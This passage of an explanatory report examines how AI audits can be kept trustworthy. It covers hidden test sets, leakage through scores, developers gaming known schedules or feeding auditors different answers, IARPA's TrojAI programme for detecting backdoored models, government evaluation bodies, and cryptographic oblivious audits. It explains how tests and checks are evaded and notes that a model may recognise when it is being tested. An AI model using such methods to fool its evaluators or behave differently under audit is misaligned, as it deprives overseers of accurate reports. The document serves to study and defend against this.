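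Truong and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for how many tasks to draw in each round. For 1,000 tasks, a σ of 0.4 and an auditor that renews a tenth of its test per round, the rule gives about four tasks. A score based on four tasks has a standard error of 20 points. That might be precise enough for a leaderboard that averages many rounds, but not for deciding whether a company may release a model. The rule adds the penalties for noise and leakage without weighting them. A regulator that needs precise scores should give noise more weight, draw more tasks and accept having to renew its test faster.

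To test the theory, the researchers simulated the game with partly real data. They took the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and estimated eight skills that explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. From these they built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated auditor knew about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills, so it could improve at one only by getting worse at others.

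When the auditor published its tasks, the developer neglected the four skills that the auditor didn't know about, however many tasks were on the list. When the auditor drew a task at random, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on built nearly the best possible model. The benefit of drawing at random was smaller when the developer knew of fewer skills or had fewer practice tasks, and having many of one did not make up for having too few of the other.

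The researchers then ran the game for 200 rounds. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the auditor revealed more tasks per round. When the auditor renewed 10% or 20% of its test each round, the loss rose at first, then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and renewing the test slowly, which is how many benchmarks work by default.

The experiment used a simulated developer that behaved as the theory assumes, so the results are weak evidence of how real companies would respond. The corrections may also be hard to achieve. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

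### Learning a hidden test from its scores

In the repeated game, the developer learns which tasks the auditor drew. An auditor could instead keep the tasks secret permanently and release only the scores. Machine-learning competitions have long worked roughly this way, and their organisers have found that entrants can learn a lot about the hidden test from scores alone.

Suppose a developer has an auditor's 500 requests but not the list of which ones a model should refuse. It submits answers chosen by coin toss and sees the score, which will be close to 50% but rarely exactly 50%. If the score is below 50%, the developer reverses every answer, which turns 48% into 52%. After 400 such submissions, it takes a majority vote on each request. The combined answers would score about 76%, but the developer has learned nothing about dangerous requests and would still get only 50% on new ones.

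An honest developer can do the same thing slowly and without noticing. It tries a change to its model, checks the score on the hidden test and keeps the change if the score rises. Some of those changes will have raised the score only because of quirks in the 500 requests.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer first measures its model on its own data, and the auditor compares the result with the score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the auditor only confirms the developer's figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the auditor reports the hidden score with random noise added. The auditor also adds noise to the threshold and retires the hidden set after a fixed number of these disclosures.

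For example, a model might score 90% on the developer's requests and 89% on the hidden ones. With a threshold of about four points, the auditor would report 90%. If the developer then tuned the model until it scored 97% on its own requests, but the hidden score only rose to 90%, the auditor would report roughly 90% and have one fewer disclosure left. Dwork and colleagues tried the method on random data, where no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. After repeated use, an ordinary hidden set gave a measured accuracy of more than 60%, while the reusable one stayed near 50%.

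*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if a submission beats the same competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, almost all of the 400 coin-toss submissions would have got the same reply, so the developer could not have told which ones were better. Blum and Hardt proved that the best score on such a leaderboard stays close to its true value even after very many submissions. On real entries to a competition on the website Kaggle, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the usual leaderboard.

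Both methods protect the particular items on a test, but they don't prevent a developer from training on the test task, as Truong and colleagues point out about the Ladder. The reusable holdout may even encourage such training, because the developer has to know what kind of items are hidden in order to collect its own data of the same kind. A regulator would therefore also have to look for new kinds of task. Its job is easier than a competition organiser's in one respect, because it can restrict the number of attempts, and ten pass-or-fail verdicts would reveal very little about 500 requests.

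### When the company knows the schedule

A random draw is useful only if the company cannot see the result in advance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a fairness score to a regulator twice a year for six years. The regulator checks some of the 12 reports and flags one if it differs from the truth by more than sampling error could explain, which is about three percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people.

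The study compared five audit policies. The regulator could check a single report, every third report, or four reports chosen at random. It could also check every third report and require a minimum sample size, or check occasionally and step up the checks after a suspicious result. Under all five policies, the first audit caught a company that overstated every report by five points. A company that knew the schedule overstated only the reports that would not be checked, and was not caught under any policy. Choosing reports at random made no difference because the company knew from the start which ones would be checked. Stepping up the checks failed because the regulator never saw anything suspicious.

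Burnat and Davidson expect that a private draw would remove this advantage, although they did not simulate one. A rough calculation supports them. If the regulator secretly picks four of the 12 reports, a company that overstates one report has a one-in-three chance of being caught, and a company that overstates four has an 86% chance. The regulator can safely announce that it will check four reports at random, as long as it keeps the selection secret. It could leave a sealed copy of the selection with a third party to prove later that it didn't pick the reports to suit itself.

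Secrecy would not have stopped another of the simulated tricks, in which the company based its report on 100 people instead of 1,000. This widened the margin for sampling error from three points to about ten, so the company could overstate its score by five points without being flagged, even if the regulator checked every report. Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposed the trick at the first audit, and the rule worked just as well when the company knew about it. But it would also penalise honest companies with few users.

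### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes. Suppose an auditor marks 25 of 500 requests as dangerous when they are ordinary questions about medicine doses. A model that judges every request correctly would score 95%, while one that is too cautious about medicine but right about everything else would score 100%. If the test were public, doctors or rival developers would probably notice the mistake. Truong and colleagues concede that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

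The auditor could let independent experts review the items in confidence, and it could publish old items once it stops using them. However, developers learn more about the auditor's habits from each published item. An auditor that retires and publishes 20 tasks per round is like the one in the table above. It can sustain this practice only if it keeps finding new kinds of task to add.

If a regulator refuses to approve a model because of a hidden test, the developer also can't show that the test was faulty, because it has never seen it. The auditor could hear an appeal, show the developer the items its model failed, and then retire those items. Alternatively, a different auditor could run a second test with new items. The developer would learn less about the test items this way, but the second test would repeat any mistake the two auditors share.

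The organisation that holds a hidden test may also have a conflict of interest. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept mostly private to avoid contamination. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

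Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders at the time, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement earlier and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a further set that OpenAI would not see. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, which OpenAI had probably allowed more computing power.

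OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems that were kept secret from its competitors, and it had the most to gain from a high score. Outsiders could not check a verbal promise, so they had reason to doubt even an honest result. The extra set of problems was a sensible safeguard, but it could reassure people only once they knew that it existed, who had seen it and how o3 did on it. Publishing a list of everyone with access would not have revealed any of the problems.

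### The dispute over bank stress tests

American banks recently won a long dispute with the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, over the secrecy of its annual test of large banks. The test estimates how much these banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps determine how much capital they must hold, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Fed used to keep the details of its models secret. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise the tests, and industry groups sued it the same month. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they argued that the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

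In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michael Barr, her predecessor, cast the only vote against the proposal.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. They could also make their accounts look safer around test time, or temporarily hedge against the losses in the scenario. If many banks favoured the same assets because the models understated their risks, the test could create new risks for the financial system. He also expected banks to put less work into their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, which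 would lead to a "model monoculture".

Barr also objected that banks would use their comments to complain about the parts of the models that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test. Appeals against an AI audit could have the same effect. A developer would challenge the items its model failed, some of which would turn out to be faulty, but it would have no reason to report faulty items that its model passed. To correct errors in both directions, an auditor would also have to review the items that models passed.

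The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other groups defended openness in a joint statement, saying that public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital more carefully. This is the earlier argument about hidden errors, and it has some force because a bank may know things about its loans that the Fed's models get wrong. Barr's argument is also untested. He noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

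He also warned that the review process would make the tests slow to adapt. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported in February that the Fed would leave capital requirements based on the tests unchanged until 2027 while it continued its overhaul. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, cited this as an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because the requirements would not reflect banks' current risks. The example is modest because the freeze was temporary.

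*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Bao's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, gives the details. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base capital requirements on the average of a bank's last two results. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, without changing much overall. Barr again cast the only vote against.

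An AI regulator would face similar pressure if its test could keep a product off the market, because companies would have a strong reason to sue. A test that depended entirely on secrecy might not survive a lawsuit. The regulator would be in a better position if it published its scoring rules, the broad risks it tests for and the way it draws items, and kept only the items and the draw secret. It could then explain a decision without giving away the next test. If in doubt, it should start by publishing less, because it can release more later. Barr pointed out that once the Fed had published its models, it could not take them back if the comments showed that publication had been a mistake.

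Some critics of the Fed want less to depend on the stress test. In September 2025 Barr suggested separating capital levels from stress-test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Bao reports a similar view from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, who would use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and require them to fix problems. A bank or an AI developer has less reason to game a test that carries no automatic penalty, and weaker grounds for demanding to see it. But if a secret test showed that a model helps people make weapons, the regulator would want to act on the result, and the developer would want to see the evidence.

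## Test sets held by governments

A government can keep test items secret from developers by running the test on its own computers. In a sequestered test, entrants submit their software, officials run it on hidden items in a closed system, and only the results leave that system. The best-documented example in AI is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI tested tools for finding hidden backdoors in models, not developers' claims to understand their models, but a regulator could use much the same setup to check such claims. The programme's records also show which kinds of gaming a closed test prevents.

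### How TrojAI's closed test worked

IARPA began the programme in 2020 because organisations often get AI models from outside suppliers and cannot see how the suppliers trained them. A supplier, or someone who tampered with its data, could have planted a backdoor, which IARPA calls a trojan. A model with a trojan works normally until a trigger appears in its input. In one early set of models, the trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, which made a model mistake that sign for another. Research teams from universities and companies wrote programs, called detectors, that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan.

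*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST and its partners built the models and ran the tests. They produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. NIST usually divided the models for each round of testing into three sets. It published the training set, scored every submitted detector on a hidden test set, and ran only the best detectors on a second hidden set, the holdout. The image round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

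A submission went through these steps:

1. The team packed its detector into a single file, with all the software it needed, and put the file in a shared online folder.
2. NIST's system, which checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied the file into a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated inside a larger one.
3. The system cut the virtual machine off from the internet and ran the detector on the hidden models.
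4. It calculated the score, posted it on a public leaderboard, and sent any relevant logs to the team.

NIST made each team wait between submissions to stop teams from overloading its machines, but the wait also limited how often a team could learn from its scores. Teams could use a separate server, which held only published models, to fix technical faults.

NIST kept the test models from the teams because a researcher who had them could have examined them by hand and learned how the trojans behaved, and IARPA wanted detectors that worked without human help. The closed system still had one possible leak. A detector could, in principle, copy details of the hidden models into its logs, so anyone who runs such a test has to control what the logs contain.

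NIST planted the trojans itself, so it knew which models had them. But a badly trained model may still misread a sign without any trojan, and a detector can mistake that error for evidence of one. NIST therefore tried to make all the models accurate. It set aside 28,235 models, some because they were not accurate enough and others because it had more than it needed. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

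### Overfitting and specialisation

In the early rounds, NIST scored detectors as follows:

score = average of −ln(probability given to the right answer)

A lower score is better. A detector that always answers "50%" scores about 0.69. The target was 0.345, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time. NIST later switched to AUROC because the first measure encouraged teams to give cautious answers close to 50%.

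After the February 2021 round, NIST checked whether the detectors had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of particular models instead of general signs of a trojan. A team that had memorised the published models would do much better on those than on either hidden set, and one that had learned about the test set through repeated submissions would do better on that set than on the holdout.

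NIST often found the first pattern but not the second. The team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers started badly. Its next three submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on both hidden sets. The following submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the target. Ten of the team's detectors from this round averaged 0.326 on the measure above, and only one other team had detectors that NIST considered good enough to analyze further.

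The hidden models exposed memorisation, and the teams apparently did not learn the test set from their scores. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few teams in one round. The team members were also researchers working under contract, who had less to gain from gaming the test than a company awaiting product approval.

NIST kept its test models hidden, but many detectors still became specialised to the models of a single round. Reese and colleagues report that NIST took the detectors from three successive image rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. The ARM-UCSD team's detectors for December 2020 did well in that round but poorly on the models from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors for February 2021 did well on that round's models but not on the older ones. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers was an exception, as its detectors generalised more widely with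 each round. All three rounds involved the same task, so even a small change in how NIST built the models could make a high-scoring detector perform poorly. A regulator that kept drawing test items from the same source would not have discovered this weakness.

The results for large language models were worse. The rounds for these models included only 194 of the 19,264 models and had no holdout, so NIST could not repeat its check for teams that had learned the test set. One round had 12 test models. If a detector is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 12 percentage points on 12 models, compared with about two on 288.

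The detectors also had trouble with large models. Some looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which worked best on small models because the traces of a trojan are hard to find among billions of numbers. Others worked backwards to find the trigger. These worked better than the first kind as models grew, but there are too many possible texts to search, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. For today's largest models, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also found no way to be certain that a trojan had been removed. An auditor therefore could not use these tools to confirm a developer's claim that a frontier model has no backdoor, even if NIST had tested them carefully.

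### NIST's tests for companies

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software in a similar way for many years. Companies submit finished programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that it does not release, such as visa and police photographs, and publishes each company's error rates. A company can enter a new program only every few months, so it cannot use the scores for day-to-day tuning. Over several years, however, it can learn where its software is weak and what data to collect, because NIST reports error rates separately for different kinds of photographs and groups of people. If the hidden photographs resemble those that customers use, fixing those weaknesses leads to better software. Software that does well on NIST's tests may still do badly on a kind of photograph that NIST doesn't have.

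In summer 2026 NIST started a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Entry is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. According to its road map, NIST (2026) also invites organisations to contribute private datasets, each with a task for models to perform, and in return measures how well leading models do on them. The programme began with three tasks, for which NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of one unnamed example model:

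| Task | Hidden trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an image from a quantum device shows no dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Check whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.07 |

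Only the test items are secret. For the quantum task, NIST (2026) published a specification that describes the images, the form of the answer and the scoring formula. Under that formula, the example model did worse than a program that ignored the image and gave each of the three possibilities a probability of one-third, which would score 0.22 or better. On the genetic task, the example model also did worse than tossing a coin, which would give an average error rate of 0.5.

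AITE removes one obstacle to honest comparison, because every model faces the same items and no developer has trained on them. NIST publishes each entrant's name and scores, so a company that expects to do badly has a reason to stay away. In the FAQ of *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but none so far covers dangerous requests or requires a developer to explain or predict anything.

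### What the US and UK institutes hold

The tests that matter most for safety belong to two other bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's testing centre, CAISI, which by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Five leading American developers have signed voluntary agreements to let CAISI test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI will test these three companies' models in classified environments and study versions with reduced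 safeguards or none.

CAISI keeps some of its tests private. In one, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI (2026) used it in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model matched American ones released about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about eight months behind. The two software tests gave these results:

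| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's drop may mean that it had prepared for the public test, or that PortBench is harder for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini, from OpenAI, dropped slightly further, which supports the second explanation. DeepSeek also did badly on hacking challenges that CAISI had taken from a university's training platform, so the choice of tests probably mattered as well as their secrecy. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. This was important because a US government body has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, and outsiders cannot run PortBench.

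CAISI and Scale AI also developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, but they found no such relationship. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. This result would count against a developer's claim that its model refuses because it weighs risk against benefit.

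DualChem is less secret than a test that never leaves a government building. The company Scale helped write it and had run it on about 30 models by the time it was announced. If Scale ran it through the developers' own services, the questions have already passed through those developers' computers.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, describes question sets and longer tasks on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and other risks. UK AISI tests some models before release and regards checking companies' claims about capability and safety as part of its job, but it considers the science too immature for it to certify a model as safe. Its examiners try out prompts and tools to get the best performance from a model. They do this on tasks separate from the test items, because otherwise they could overestimate what the model can do.

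The two institutes publish scores and methods but not their private test items. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. They also listed ways the simulation was easier than a real attack, such as having nobody defending the network. CAISI also publishes guidance for other testers. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do.

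The US government has been much less open about another test. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers whose models pass the threshold are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted organisations get it. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for these tests. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or a starting date. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

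### When both sides have secrets

TrojAI's teams gave NIST their programs, so NIST never had to show anyone its hidden models. But developers of commercial AI models are usually unwilling to hand over the weights. If the government tests a model through the developer's service instead, the developer can record the test questions.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P is the information that a party wants to keep private, and R is the information it requires from the other party. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

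P(developer) ∩ R(auditor)

P(auditor) ∩ R(developer)

A developer may want to keep secret much of what an auditor needs to see. Developers guard their weights, training data and safety measures for commercial and security reasons, while an auditor may need the model's internal activity, a version without safeguards, and proof that the tested version is the one on sale. The auditor also wants to hide the test questions, both to keep them out of training data and because some contain dangerous information. But a developer that fails may need to see the questions to correct the fault or dispute the result.

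Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number, so that an auditor can confirm which version it tested without learning how the model works. Test questions are harder to protect. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, had to run OpenAI's o3 through OpenAI's service, so they used only their "semi-private" questions and withheld the fully hidden set. Bucknall and colleagues cite this case and conclude that existing arrangements are rarely designed with the auditor's privacy in mind.

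The problem mostly disappears with open-weight models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented computers, so DeepSeek did not see PortBench. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its setup wasn't lowering the model's performance. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to the way the model was hosted.

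For closed models, the classified environments in the May 2026 agreements could protect both sides if the developer's staff cannot see the questions and the government's staff cannot copy the weights. The published accounts do not explain how this will work. The two sides could also use a sealed computer that neither controls. The developer would load the encrypted model, the government would load the encrypted questions, and an agreed program would release only the score. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, and they would have to check the program because a badly written one could release the questions along with the score.

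CAISI is working on a software approach with OpenMined, a non-profit whose program PySyft lets a researcher analyse data without seeing or copying it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes the aim as testing AI systems even when nobody can share the underlying data, models or test items. The agreement is for research, and CAISI has not announced any results. Even if the method works, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

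### What a government test adds

A government's main advantage in holding tests is its knowledge, since a private organisation can keep a test just as secret. UK AISI notes that state bodies can use national security expertise in their tests, and a company could not easily write realistic questions about weapons without it. Governments can also ask for models without safeguards and provide classified facilities for testing them. CAISI does not depend on developers for money, whereas Epoch AI did when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

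A publicly owned test can still be biased or wrong. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the classified cyber test and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers' money, assess the models before the government decides. TrojAI is a better example. NIST published its scoring rules, its training models and a detailed account of its difficulties, and the test still worked because the test models stayed hidden.

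None of the government tests described here examines a developer's understanding of its model. PortBench, DualChem and the cyber tests measure what a model does, so they can support or refute only claims about behaviour. TrojAI came closer to testing claims about a model's inner workings, since its detectors had to find trojans hidden inside models. But success on hundreds of small models shows that a detector works on such models, not that anyone understands a particular large one.

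NIST could adapt TrojAI's system to test a prediction claim. The developer would submit a program that forecasts which requests its model will refuse. NIST would run the program in a sealed machine on hidden requests, then compare the forecasts with the model's actual answers. The developer would never see the requests, so NIST could use them again. But the developer could cheat by putting a copy of the model inside the program, which would forecast almost perfectly without demonstrating any understanding of the model. A limit on computing power would prevent this. Each of TrojAI's virtual machines initially had a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a frontier model. A smaller model that behaves similarly would still fit, so the developer's program should also have to forecast better than an outsider's program under the same limit.

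## Catching a developer that answers auditors differently from users

NIST could hide TrojAI's test models because it ran the teams' programs on its own machines. Most auditors have to send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can see them. The developer may recognise the auditor's account or style of question. It often also knows the audit date, because regulators generally have to notify a company beforehand, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out. This makes answer manipulation possible: giving the auditor different answers from those ordinary users would get.

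A developer can answer auditors differently from users without retraining its model. If the model answers one in ten dangerous requests, a small program could replace those answers with refusals whenever the request comes from the auditor. Other users would still get the dangerous answers. Researchers who study online platforms have faced a similar problem. A study of whether Facebook's recommendations polarise people drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. The difference may have been innocent, but readers could not be sure which version of the algorithm the results described.

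Most research on this problem concerns small classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It usually measures fairness between two groups, using the demographic parity gap:

gap = share of group A approved − share of group B approved

If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap in approval rates is 0.10. An auditor could calculate the same kind of gap between how often a language model refuses dangerous requests in English and in Swahili.

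### Switching models after the audit

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers honestly during the audit and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it can answer all others differently. An audit is manipulation-proof if its conclusion still holds after any such switch. More exactly, the auditor publishes an estimate of the gap and a permitted error, ε. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if the gap is within ε of the estimate for every model that the company could be using and that agrees with the recorded answers.

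A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this standard. Suppose a lender rejects all men and has 2,000 female applicants. The auditor asks about 1,000 of the women, chosen at random, and finds that the lender approves 500. The estimated gap of 50 percentage points between women's and men's approval rates is probably close to the truth. But after the audit, the lender can change its decisions on the other 1,000 women. Its approval rate for women could then be anywhere from 25%, if it rejects them all, to 75%, if it approves them all.

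The auditor can do better if it knows what kind of model the lender uses. If the lender approves everyone above a certain income, the auditor can ask about an income in the middle of the range, then one in the middle of the half that contains the threshold, and so on. Ten questions locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the range, and the lender cannot move it outside that interval without contradicting an earlier answer. Yan and Zhang designed audits that use such knowledge. The best one takes too long to calculate in practice, so they also offered a faster approximation.

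This approach fails for models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* With such a model, the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. After the audit, the gaps that remain possible cover a range of:

2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked)

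Before the audit, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Checking 10% of each group reduces the range only to 1.8, and getting it down to 0.1 would require checking 95%. It makes no difference which members of a group the auditor picks, so no strategy can do better than a random sample.

A company might avoid very flexible models if they made worse decisions. To test whether they do, Godinot and colleagues tried 500 configurations of four common kinds of model on three datasets, about students' exam results, criminal reoffending and incomes. The audits covered 10% of each dataset. More flexible models were harder to audit, and on two of the datasets the remaining range came close to 2. For each kind of model on each dataset, they compared the most accurate configuration with the one hardest to audit, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons the difference in accuracy was below 1%. On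 the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were fairly easy to audit, so an honest company would cause auditors little trouble. But a company that wanted to mislead the auditor could choose a configuration that is harder to audit and lose almost no accuracy.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can always get away with. After an audit of B questions, it can widen the gap by at least:

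(N − B) ÷ s

Here s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions the company would reverse if nobody were checking. Suppose a lender approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. To favour men as much as possible, it would approve the other 500 men and reject the 500 women it had approved, so N is 1,000. An auditor with 400 questions can block at most 400 of these reversals, so the gap in approval rates can still grow from zero to 0.6. The gap grew less than this in experiments with real classifiers, because a trained model cannot easily reverse arbitrary decisions, but a company could avoid that difficulty by adding exceptions by hand.

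### Why the auditor's own knowledge must be private

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied the case where a company changes its answers during an audit. The auditor can compare these answers with what it already knows about the task. For example, someone auditing a filter for harmful posts might have a collection of posts that any reasonable filter would allow. The researchers call this knowledge a prior and define it as the set of models the auditor would find plausible.

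An auditor's prior, meaning its expectations about which models are plausible, is provably useless if the company knows it. As long as at least one plausible model is fair, the company can give that model's answers and appear both fair and honest. An auditor that judges plausibility with a public dataset has this problem, because the company can use the same dataset.

The auditor should therefore collect its own cases, work out the right answers and keep them private. It can then flag a company that gets too many wrong, since answers that fake fairness are often less accurate. But the auditor has to allow for honest mistakes. In the experiments, honest models were wrong in roughly 10–20% of cases, so a company could pass off some false answers as ordinary errors.

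The researchers tested this with US census records, which models used to predict whether people had jobs, and with photographs of celebrities. To fake fairness, they applied four published methods for making models fairer, but only to the auditor's questions. The simulated company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the gap it could hide fell to zero for the task of telling whether a celebrity was smiling, which models do accurately. In the other three settings, the company could still hide some unfairness.

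The method also fails completely if the auditor's correct answers show no gap between the groups, because a developer can then fake fairness without moving its answers away from the correct ones. Safety tests have this problem because the correct response to a request for a poison recipe, for example, is always a refusal. A developer that fakes refusals will therefore match the auditor's answers better than an honest one. To catch it, the auditor needs to know what responses users receive.

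### The oblivious audit

The oblivious audit that Godinot and colleagues proposed in August 2026 is for a developer that changes its answers during the audit. Meta could watch which searches regulators made, and this method is meant to deprive a developer of that information. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate questions, such as 2,000 loan applications.
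2. The developer runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the table, so that it cannot change the answers later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor secretly draws some of the questions at random, perhaps 400, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and passes the developer if the gap is within a set tolerance.

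The third step depends on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's table without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The developer multiplies the table by this list without decrypting it and sends back the result. Entries multiplied by 0 disappear, so when the auditor decrypts the result, only the answer it wanted remains. Because the developer does the same calculation on every entry, it cannot tell which one the auditor wanted. The auditor learns only the 400 answers it would have received in an ordinary audit.

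Hiding the selection doesn't reveal false answers. For that, the auditor includes check questions, to which it already knows the model's real answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier through an ordinary user's account. One false answer to a check question exposes the developer:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

Here the developer has changed m of n answers, k is the number of check questions, and q is the chance that the developer fails to recognise a check question.

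In an ordinary audit of 200 men and 200 women, changing one answer moves the gap by 0.005. A developer whose gap is 0.01 above the tolerance has to change only two answers. If the auditor has 20 check questions and the developer recognises none of them, the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − 2 ÷ 400)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

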